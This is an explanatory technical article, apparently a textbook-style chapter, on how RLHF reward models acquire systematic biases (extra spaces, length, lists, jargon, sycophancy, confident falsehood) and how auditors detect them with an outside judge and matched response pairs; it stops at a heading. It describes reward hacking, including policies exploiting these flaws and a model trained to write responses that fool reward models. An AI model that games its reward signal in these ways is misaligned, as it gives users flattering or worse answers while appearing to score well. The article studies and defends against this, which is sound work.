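# Finding reward model biases with an external judge as a check

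## What reward models are and why a second evaluator is needed

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how highly people would rate the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, towards qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a tone that suits the question. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

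A reward model can misjudge responses in systematic ways. Skywork-V2-8B, a publicly downloadable reward model, often scores a response higher when it has extra spaces between its words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found this bias with an automatic search, described in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. In their method, a language model proposes a feature of responses, a program measures whether the reward model favours it, and a second evaluator compares responses with and without it. The second evaluator is needed because of how developers build and use reward models.

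### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

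A comparison consists of a prompt x and two responses to it. A labeller picks the better response (y⁺) over the other (y⁻). Labellers may be paid annotators, chatbot users, or a language model following written instructions. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine-made one less than a cent. He describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias" and machine labels as the reverse. People make careless mistakes and disagree with one another, while a model repeats the same mistake throughout the data. Some labelling screens let people record how strongly they prefer one response, but training usually uses only the choice itself. The data doesn't include the labeller's reasons.

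To make the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number at the end of the response. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Each contestant has a hidden strength p, and contestant i beats contestant j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the score, turns this into

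P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1 point above another. Then σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller did choose it and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The predicted probability is 88% for a 2-point gap and 50% for equal scores.

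A reward model's preference predictions depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response's score leaves those predictions unchanged, so a score of 12 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the score of another response to that prompt.

### What the policy does with the score

In the last step the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, known as the reference model. The quantity to maximise is then

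average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and β sets the price of moving. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, recall, this problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

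That formula shows why small errors in the score matter. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and β is 0.1, the ideal policy produces a response that scores 1 point higher e¹⁰ times as often, or about 22,000 times. Among labellers, the same gap corresponds to only a 73–27 split. Even a gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a nearly even split, makes the favoured response 2.7 times as likely. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

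### How a well-fitted model comes to favour the wrong things

The loss measures only how well the scores predict the labels, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that helps with prediction, whether or not that feature reflects quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, a public data set used to train many of the leading open reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model whose only input was formatting would minimise its loss by scoring responses with lists log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, higher than those without.

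A real reward model sees the whole text, but it may not learn to credit the content and ignore the layout, because careful answers often have both good content and good layout. When two features occur together, the comparisons don't determine how much each should count toward the score, so many different scoring functions fit the same data. Lamparth and colleagues stress that more comparisons of the same kind do not remove this ambiguity.

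Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. So on the whole, people mildly disliked what the reward model scored higher. The human figure comes from 100 pairs per feature with three votes each, which is enough to show the direction but not much more. Lists were an exception. People liked them too, and the tested reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and for vagueness. This suggests that a preference a reward model learned from skewed data may still be sound.

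Labellers also make mistakes, and a reward model that fits their choices closely will reproduce those mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the case of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert makes a similar point about flattery, which the criteria given to annotators often leave out. Written principles do not always help when a language model does the labelling. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, Google's open model, chose between responses using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded it.

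It is harder to say how much of human labelling is noise. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the human choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Noise cannot fully explain the errors, because the best result rose to 0.84 once the models also received four simple measurements: response length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity to the prompt. Crude features therefore helped predict a good part of what people chose, and a reward model trained on such choices can learn to rely on those features.

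The remaining source of error is unfamiliar text. The training comparisons cover only the kinds of response that someone collected, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores other kinds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that policy training makes this worse, because strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The bias towards extra spaces may be an example. Preference data presumably contain few pairs in which one response has triple spacing, so nothing in training would have corrected that bias.

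Some errors turn up in one reward model after another.

- On length, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that an older reward model favours wordy answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated against that habit, penalise wordiness and can rank a short wrong answer above a long right one.
- On formatting, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured a preference for bold text in Skywork-V2-8B across a broad mix of prompts, and a strong preference for lists when the user wants a how-to guide.
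- On sycophancy, the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, on questions that each model got right when the user suggested nothing.
- On confident falsehood, all five gave higher scores to a wrong answer stated flatly than to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

### Why the score cannot expose its own errors

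Suppose a reward model scores a long answer 1 point above a short one. We can't tell from the score whether the long answer contains something useful that the short one lacks or the reward model simply favours length. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a starker case, in which a reward model gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

An auditor can test whether length alone changes the score by padding a short answer with empty phrases and scoring it again. But this only shows which responses the reward model scores higher. Correcting a dangerous dosage in a medical answer might raise the score by the same amount, and that increase would be justified. To distinguish the padding from the correction, the auditor needs a judgment of the responses that does not come from the reward model.

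High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show that a reward model is free of bias. Those comparisons usually come from the same labellers as the training data and have the same biases, so if the labellers overvalue lists, a reward model that does the same will score higher for it. Separate benchmarks are better but still miss a lot. Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading test of reward models, when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that it favoured responses with extra spaces.

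People are the obvious source of an outside verdict, since the reward model is meant to predict their preferences, but they are slow and expensive. A strong language model can compare two responses and pick the better one at a small fraction of the price, though it has biases of its own. A second reward model is even cheaper to run in bulk, but a disagreement between two reward models does not by itself show which one is wrong. Questions with known answers, such as the school mathematics problems that Fein and colleagues used, provide an objective check, but they do not cover most advice, conversation and creative writing.

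In all of these checks, a second evaluator exposes only the errors it does not share with the first. If the reward model and the judge both score responses higher for flattery, their agreement will look like evidence that flattery makes a response better.

### The audit in outline

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use a language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a stand-in for people. They search the reward model for biases before anyone has trained a policy against it, because faults are easier to fix at that stage. However, they can't yet tell whether a bias will affect a trained policy, since the policy might never write the kind of text the bias favours and so might never learn to exploit it. A full audit therefore continues after their search ends. In the steps below, the target reward model is the one under audit, and an attribute is a feature of a response described in plain language, such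 as "ends with an offer of further help".

1. Define what will count as a bias: roughly, a consistent preference of the target reward model for an attribute that makes responses worse.
2. Build pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute.
3. Judge each pair with the outside evaluator, and score both responses with the target reward model.
4. Rank the candidate attributes on both results, looking for those that the reward model favours most and the judge likes least.
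5. Search further by having a language model propose variations on the best candidates, then measure those in turn.
6. Confirm the survivors on prompts that played no part in the search, with statistical tests and a human reading of the examples.
7. Test in training whether a policy rewarded by the target model picks up the attribute.
8. Repair the reward model, and check that the repair has not put a new bias in place of the old one.

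## Defining a bias as a measurable disagreement

To search for biases automatically, an auditor has to turn "a preference for something that makes responses worse" into numbers a program can compute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use two averages over the same pairs of responses, one based on the reward model's scores and the other on the judge's choices.

### The two averages

They begin with an attribute A, such as "ends with the exact phrase 'Hope this helps!'", and a yes-or-no test of whether a text has it. They also choose a set of prompts, U. For each prompt x, they need several counterfactual pairs, numbered i. Each pair has a response with the attribute, yᵢ¹, and one without it, yᵢ⁰. A language model makes the two responses as similar as it can in other respects.

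The RM bias strength is the average rise in reward when the attribute is present:

R(A) = Eₓ Eᵢ [ r(x, yᵢ¹) − r(x, yᵢ⁰) ].

Here r is the reward model's score, Eᵢ is the average over the pairs for one prompt, and Eₓ is the average over the prompts in U. The judge gives no scores and only picks a winner, so its average counts choices:

J(A) = Eₓ Eᵢ [ J(x, yᵢ¹, yᵢ⁰) ],

where J(x, yᵢ¹, yᵢ⁰) is 1 if the judge prefers the response with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the other, and 0.5 for a tie. J(A) is called the judge win rate. The attribute is a bias of the reward model if

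R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

Triple spacing meets both conditions on questions about political events and figures. It raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on which of three language models did the rewriting, and its judge win rate was 0.02. "Hope this helps!" does not meet both conditions on Python debugging questions, where it raised the score by about 0.9 points but had a judge win rate of exactly 0.50. A developer might still not want a reward model to add almost a point for a stock phrase, but the definition excludes attributes that are judged useless rather than harmful.

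Wang and colleagues point out that the same formulas work for any two evaluators, whether or not one is better than the other. The formulas identify attributes that one evaluator favors and the other disfavors. Calling such an attribute a bias of the reward model also requires trusting the judge.

### Reward points and win rates

R(A) is measured in reward points and has no upper limit, while J(A) is a share between 0 and 1. An auditor can also compute a win rate for the reward model, which is the share of pairs in which the response with the attribute scores higher. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports both R(A) and the win rate for one reward model's preference for the word "AI". On 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one response containing the word and a similar one without it. Responses with the word scored 5.84 on average and those without it scored 5.23, so R(A) was +0.61. The response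 with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. Neither figure determines the other, since a small gain on nearly every pair can produce the same R(A) as a large gain on a few pairs.

The size of R(A) also depends on the reward model's scale, but adding a constant to every score leaves R(A) unchanged. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) covers this case.

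Stretching the scores is different because doubling them all would double R(A), even though the reward model would still rank every pair the same way and get the same accuracy on benchmarks. In theory the Bradley–Terry loss fixes the scale, since a gap of 1 point should mean a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is chosen. But a reward model trained on more consistent labels should learn wider gaps, and many reward systems don't use this loss. Policy training doesn't fix the scale either, because the ideal policy depends on r/β, so developers can offset a doubled reward by doubling β.

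Suppose one reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and another's have a standard deviation of 0.5. An R(A) of +1.2 in the first model is 0.3 standard deviations, and an R(A) of +0.3 in the second is 0.6. The second bias is therefore twice as large relative to the spread of scores, even though its raw value is smaller.

Researchers rescale scores in several ways. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, shift and stretch each reward model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, report Cohen's d, which is a difference in averages divided by a standard deviation. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares training runs under five kinds of reward by setting the lowest value for each kind to 0 and the highest to 1, which makes the result sensitive to extreme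 values. Wang and colleagues don't need to rescale because they study one reward model at a time. Their criterion uses only the sign of R(A), which stretching cannot change.

### Why the definition uses matched pairs

Wang and colleagues also give a definition that needs no rewriting. It takes responses as a language model naturally writes them, sorts them by whether they have the attribute, and compares the average scores:

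R′(A) = Eₓ [ E( r(x, y) | A(y) = 1 ) − E( r(x, y) | A(y) = 0 ) ].

They call this definition natural but do not use it, because the averages are hard to estimate when an attribute is rare. One candidate bias is a brief, uncited quotation from a named official in answers to questions about made-up events. Only 1.6% of the sampled responses to those questions had one, so an auditor would need about 60 responses to a prompt to expect a single example. Triple spacing appeared in 0.0% of samples, so its average could not be estimated.

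Another problem is that natural responses with an attribute also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews, using "starts with a vowel" as the attribute because it should have almost no effect on a review's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a public reward model. Because of the typos, a plain comparison of average scores showed an apparent penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew as they misspelt more of the words.

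The same problem affects audits of real reward models. For length, complexity and helpfulness, Reber and colleagues found much larger effects when they compared natural responses than when they compared rewritten ones. They suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing natural responses. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because the older reward model that Fein and colleagues tested favoured wordy answers even with correctness held fixed.

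The natural comparison is useful for measuring whether responses with the attribute, as a policy would write them, tend to score higher, but it can't show that the attribute causes the higher scores.

Even with matched pairs, the result can depend on which response was the original. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of an attribute on responses that already have it from its effect on responses that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. For example, a writer may use a list where the content suits one, so removing it could hurt the response more than adding a list elsewhere would help. To save money, Wang and colleagues usually treat the original response as the version without the attribute, so their R(A) is mostly the effect of adding an attribute to text that lacked it.

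### Disagreement on average and on each pair

R(A) and J(A) are separate averages, and they can point in opposite directions even when the two evaluators agree on every pair. Suppose an auditor tests an attribute on 100 pairs. On 40 of them the attribute raises the reward by 3 points and the judge prefers the response that has it. On the other 60 it lowers the reward by 1 point and the judge prefers the response without it. Then

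R(A) = (40 × 3 − 60 × 1) / 100 = +0.6 and J(A) = 40 / 100 = 0.4.

This counts as a bias under the definition, even though the reward model and the judge never disagree, because R(A) gives more weight to large changes while J(A) counts every pair equally. For example, a safety warning might greatly improve responses to dangerous requests and make all other responses slightly worse.

The averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose the attribute raises the reward by 1 point on 50 pairs where the judge dislikes it, and lowers the reward by 1 point on the other 50, where the judge likes it. Then R(A) is 0 and J(A) is 0.5, so the attribute does not count as a bias under the definition, even though the reward model and the judge disagree on all 100 pairs.

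This matters more for some of the reported biases than for others. With triple spacing, the judge preferred the spaced version in only about 2% of pairs. Those pairs alone could produce an average gain of 1.2 points only if each gained about 60, which is not plausible. The reward model must have raised its score on many pairs where the judge disagreed. The case is less clear for opening an answer about politics with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias". This raised the reward by about 1.3 points, but its judge win rate was about 0.39, close to the figure in the first example. These two averages alone do not show how often the reward model and the judge disagreed.

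Bukharin and colleagues define failure on individual pairs instead. They train a language model to write responses that fool a reward model, and they count an attack as successful when it produces two responses, a and b, to one prompt such that

r(x, a) > r(x, b) while g(x, a) < g(x, b),

where g is the gold reward, the evaluation that the experiment treats as the truth. In their simulated experiments g is a larger reward model. In their tests on real reward models, human or language model judges decide which response is better.

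Two very similar responses can swap places by chance in this test, so Bukharin and colleagues add a stricter version for the simulated experiments. It uses z-scores, which express a score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the starting model's ordinary responses. A strict success requires a z-score above 0 (better than average) from the target reward model and below −1.96 (among the worst few percent) from the gold reward.

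Textfooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the ordinary rule and on none under the strict rule. Attacks from the model that Bukharin and colleagues trained succeeded on 100% under both. However, the strict rule requires a gold reward that gives scores, so it doesn't work with a judge that only picks a winner.

Wang and colleagues deliberately make the two responses in each pair nearly identical, so chance reversals would be a serious problem if they counted individual pairs. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of this noise and supports a general claim about an attribute, which a single misjudged pair can't do. An auditor can report both the averages and the share of pairs on which the two evaluators disagree.

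For questions with known answers, an auditor can decide the correct ranking of responses in advance, without a judge. Fein and colleagues did this for answers with and without expressions of doubt. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong answer, then a plain wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

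### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure both the average and the disagreements on individual pairs. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the response with more of a feature above the response with less. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. In the first example above, skew would be 40% and miscalibration 0%. In the second, skew would be 50% and miscalibration 100%.

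The researchers applied both measures to four reward models, all trained on the Skywork comparisons. The prompts for length, lists and jargon were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is "just lazy". For vagueness, they used questions about language technology research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, and paid annotators judged the rest.

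Across all the features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The separate figures show why skew needs a human figure beside it:

- The reward models preferred the response with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of pairs. This was the highest skew of the five features, but people liked lists about as much.
- They preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. The two rates fall on opposite sides of one half, as in Wang and colleagues' definition of a bias.
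- They preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people. Both rates are below one half, so a rule based on which side of one half each rate falls would find no bias. Yet the reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did.

Wang and colleagues' criterion could miss a bias like the one towards jargon, because it tests only whether the reward model and the judge have opposite preferences, not whether one has a stronger preference than the other.

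Miscalibration has its own weakness, because the human verdict on a single pair can be unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that, excluding ties and three-way splits, annotators sided with the majority 86% of the time for vagueness and 81% for lists, but only 74% for flattery and 72% for length. Three people choosing by coin toss would average 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise.

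The reward models chose the more flattering response slightly less often than people did, yet differed from the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Much of this disagreement, which the similar averages hide, may be noise in the votes. The human averages are more trustworthy because random errors in individual votes tend to cancel out.

### A bias belongs to a set of prompts

R(A) and J(A) are both averages over the prompts in U, so a different set of prompts can give a different answer. Wang and colleagues found this when they checked their method against earlier work on formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had reported strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in many evaluators, including people and GPT-4.

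Wang and colleagues measured seven formatting features in Skywork-V2-8B, first on 512 prompts from a broad mix of public data sets and then on 64 requests for how-to guides. The table gives R(A) with its 95% confidence interval.

| Attribute | Broad mix | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Affirmative phrases | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
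| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

Lists made no measurable difference on the broad mix but had the largest effect on how-to requests. An auditor who used only the broad mix would have concluded that this reward model does not particularly favor lists.

These figures show the reward model's preferences but not the judge's, so those preferences may or may not be biases. For example, someone who asks how to unblock a sink may well want numbered steps, in which case the judge would prefer the list too.

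Wang and colleagues search for biases one topic at a time because a reward model's preferences can vary by topic. After finding the triple-spacing bias on political questions, they measured R(A) for it on all 20 of their topics, with 240 measurements per topic. R(A) was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven, ranging from −3.68 on requests to draft a workplace email to +2.37 on requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. It was usually positive for conversational questions that call for plain text, and negative for requests for code, mathematics or scientific explanations.

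The gains and penalties almost cancel across the 20 topics. With topics weighted equally, triple spacing raises the reward by an average of only about 0.07 points, so a search that pooled the topics could easily have missed it.

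## Building response pairs that differ in one attribute

The accuracy of R(A) and J(A) depends on how well the response pairs isolate the attribute. If the two responses in a pair also differ in length or tone, that difference affects both averages, and the auditor will mistake its effect for the attribute's.

### From a topic to a pair

Wang and colleagues start with 20 handwritten one-line topics, such as requests to interpret a dream or to critique the user's own writing. For each topic, one language model proposes n concrete situations in which a user might make such a request. Another model writes m different prompts for each situation, giving m × n prompts per topic. Starting from situations helps keep the prompts varied.

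Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, then answer the prompts. The program picks among them at random and discards any response still unfinished after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The rewriter receives the prompt, one of these responses and the attribute, with instructions to make the smallest edit that adds the attribute while keeping the length, style and tone about the same. It must also leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the attribute requires a change. Otherwise it might correct errors along the way, and the effect of those corrections on the reward would look like an effect of the attribute. The list of things to hold fixed can change with the test. For formatting features, Wang and colleagues added the factual content and all other formatting.

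One of their prompts asks whether an update to the video game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC players play together. The original response is a single sentence saying that the model can't verify this. The attribute to add is a brief, uncited quotation from a named official or agency. The rewriter kept the original sentence and added six words, which attribute an invented quotation, "No crossplay changes," to the game's developer, FromSoftware.

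### What else an edit changes

Other pairs differ in more than the intended attribute. One user asks for confirmation that aircraft trails are a plot to control the population, and the original response is "I can't help with that." Adding the attribute, a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, lengthens the response from five words to 18. Across the topic, this attribute raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the rewriter. The reward model may score the response higher because it mentions a professional, or because something considerate follows a curt refusal. An auditor could separate these explanations by adding a different polite sentence of the same length to the same refusals and comparing the gains.

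Wang and colleagues print three random pairs for this attribute and three for another, whether the response describes the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. Five of the six pairs start from a refusal. In one, the rewriter left a stray vertical bar mid-sentence.

*Compared to What?* (2026) gives a general reason why careful instructions can't remove the problem. A language model reads an attribute only through particular words, and those words have their own grammar, associations and frequency. Every edit is therefore a "compound treatment" that changes both the attribute and its wording. The problem also affects older test sets. In a benchmark that *VoirDire* (2026) reuses, GPT-4 edited answers to 142 questions to add rich formatting or references, and some of those edits also rephrased or expanded the answer.

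### Several rewriters and an unedited baseline

Each language model edits in its own way, so Wang and colleagues use three from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. If an attribute raises the reward whichever model adds it, the increase is less likely to come from how one model edits. To save money, they use only GPT-5-mini during the search and add the other two for the final measurements.

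A second economy is to use the unedited response as the version without the attribute. Strictly, the rewriter should also remove the attribute from any response that already has it. Skipping this step weakens the contrast. Suppose a share b of the original responses already has the attribute, a share s has it after rewriting, and its true effect is always d. If the edits change nothing else, then

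measured effect = (s − b) × d.

For most of the 17 final candidates, b was 6% or less, so the loss is small. For one candidate, telling a conspiracy believer that vigilance shows responsible scepticism, b was 33.1% and s was 99.9%, so the measured effect would be about two thirds of the true one.

This dilution can hide a bias but can't create one. A more serious problem is that a rewriter has edited only one response in each pair. If the rewriter tidies the prose whenever it edits, every response with the attribute will be tidier than its partner. If it inserts sentences clumsily, the judge may reject the edited response regardless of the attribute.

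### Four checks on the pairs

Wang and colleagues ran four checks on their pairs. In the first, GPT-5-mini judged whether each rewritten response had the attribute. The share that did ranged from 77.3% to 99.9% across the 17 candidates, and only one candidate fell below 90%. The edits therefore usually succeeded, but this check did not test whether they changed anything else.

The second check compared the rewriters. Using 4,320 edits, Wang and colleagues correlated the reward changes that each pair of rewriters produced from the same original responses. The correlations were 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53, so one rewriter's results account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's (the square of the correlation). The effect of a single edit therefore depends heavily on which rewriter made it, though averages can still agree well. For triple spacing, the three rewriters produced nearly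 identical spreads of reward changes, but for claims to "continuously learn" the spreads differed by more than chance would explain.

A correlation also ignores constant shifts, so it would still be perfect if one rewriter's edits always earned 5 points more than another's. Rewriters can also agree because they share a fault. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports an example from a related task, in which a model checks claims against evidence. Changing the rewriter gave broadly similar results, but in two of the test conditions, about a quarter of the rewrites had a new hedging word just before a number, unit or comparison, which can change what a claim means. The main trend remained when the researchers dropped those rewrites. An auditor of reward models could run a similar check by dropping faulty rewrites and comparing the results.

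For the third check, GPT-5-mini scored each pair from 1 to 10 on whether the edit was minimal. It gave 9 or 10 to 95% of Claude Haiku's edits, 97% of Grok's and 99% of its own. These scores suggest that gross errors were rare, but *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) suggests that such scoring can miss subtle ones. Language model judges in that paper had to reject passages whose meaning had changed. Depending on the judge, they wrongly approved the same change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. One judge identified a change from "often" to "always" but rated it minor and approved the passage. Giving the judges a checklist cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. An auditor could likewise replace the single overall score with separate questions about facts, tone and qualifiers, and use a program to count the words.

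Even an accurate rubric score can't rule out that a leftover difference between the two responses affects the reward. A reward model that adds a point for extra spaces may also respond to other changes a reader would consider trivial.

In the fourth check, one language model compared original and rewritten responses and guessed which attribute had been changed. Another rated how close the guess was, from 1 to 5. In 93% of 255 cases the rating was 4 or 5, meaning the guess was essentially the same attribute. This suggests that the attribute was usually the most obvious difference between the responses, but the check may miss smaller differences, such as an extra ten words.

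### When the rewriters disagree

The candidate with the 77.3% success rate, B17 in Wang and colleagues' numbering, comes from requests for TikTok video ideas. It describes responses that use long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs where short, punchy lines would suit the format. The table shows the effects of B17 and three other candidates on the reward, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
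|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 ± 0.30 | +1.20 ± 0.29 | +1.00 ± 0.52 |
| Cognitive psychology vocabulary | +2.22 ± 0.46 | +0.42 ± 0.39 | +0.24 ± 0.25 |
| A silent or natural-sound version of each video idea | +3.06 ± 0.59 | +2.01 ± 0.54 | +0.01 ± 0.57 |
| Long bullets or paragraphs (B17) | +6.37 ± 0.83 | +0.27 ± 0.70 | +0.99 ± 0.69 |

B17 failed Wang and colleagues' final test, which requires the evidence to hold for at least two of the three rewriters. Claude Haiku's edits had no measurable effect on the reward. With GPT-5-mini as the only rewriter, B17 would have had the largest effect of the 17 candidates, and even the average across the three rewriters, +2.54, would suggest a strong bias.

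Length is a plausible cause of the disagreement. The rewriters were told to keep the length the same, which is hardly possible when turning short lines into long paragraphs. GPT-5-mini may have written more text, while the others may have merged the existing lines. The other two probably did make the edit despite their smaller effects, since the judge disliked all three versions and preferred Claude Haiku's in only 18% of pairs. Comparing word counts before and after each edit would test this explanation.

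B17 also shows a risk of searching with one rewriter. A search that uses only GPT-5-mini is more likely to select attributes that earn more reward only when GPT-5-mini adds them. GPT-5-mini gave the largest effect for 12 of the 17 final candidates, compared with the five or six expected by chance, though this may also be because it makes bigger edits than the other rewriters. Either way, an auditor should not report the effect size from the search as the size of the bias.

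### Rewriting twice

Using several rewriters does not help with habits they all share, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues address this by putting both members of the pair through the rewriter. If a response has the attribute, the rewriter removes it, then adds it back to the rewritten version. If the response lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it, then removes it from the rewritten version. The auditor compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the original.

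To see what cancels, describe a response by three things: w, which is 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if not; z, the features that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language; and m, the features that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling and formality. Reber and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, the reward is a sum of two parts:

r = u(w, z) + v(m).

Take a response that has the attribute and whose disturbable features are m₀. The first rewrite removes the attribute and leaves features m₁. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives

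[u(1, z) − u(0, z)] + [v(m₀) − v(m₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute, and the second is an error caused by the rewriter's habits. The second rewrite restores the attribute and leaves features m₂. Comparing the two rewrites gives

[u(1, z) − u(0, z)] + [v(m₂) − v(m₁)].

Reber and colleagues also assume that m₁ and m₂ are random draws from the same distribution. The last bracket then averages to zero across responses, though it may not be zero for a single response. They prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

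A film review from Reber and colleagues' typo experiment shows how a second rewrite corrects the estimate. The attribute was "starts with a vowel". The review began "It wsa great to see smoe" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite started with "It" again but kept the correct spelling, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the error from single rewrites grew as the researchers misspelt more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

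The second rewrite helped less in other tests. In one, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that the longer ones were more often positive. Both methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became gradually more negative as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger. In another test, they measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model while changing how often helpful responses were also complex. Both estimates stayed nearly constant, though the double-rewrite estimate varied less. So the second rewrite matters most when the rewriter changes something that strongly affects the reward model's score.

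NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including one towards length. With double rewrites, the improvement on length looked smaller than it first had, and the corrections may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

Bharadwaj and colleagues later used double rewrites to build their own pairs, so their human annotators also compared two rewritten texts. This keeps the rewriter's general polish from favouring one side in the human votes.

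The weakest assumption in double rewriting is that both rewrites introduce the same kinds of unintended changes. If adding jargon makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, the difference in length will not cancel, so double rewriting would not fix B17 if length is the cause. The sum in the first formula can also fail, for instance if a reward model penalises typos more heavily in formal writing. Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

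The extra cost is modest. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Wang and colleagues use several rewriters instead. An auditor could combine the two safeguards, since each guards against errors that the other doesn't.

### Adding and removing
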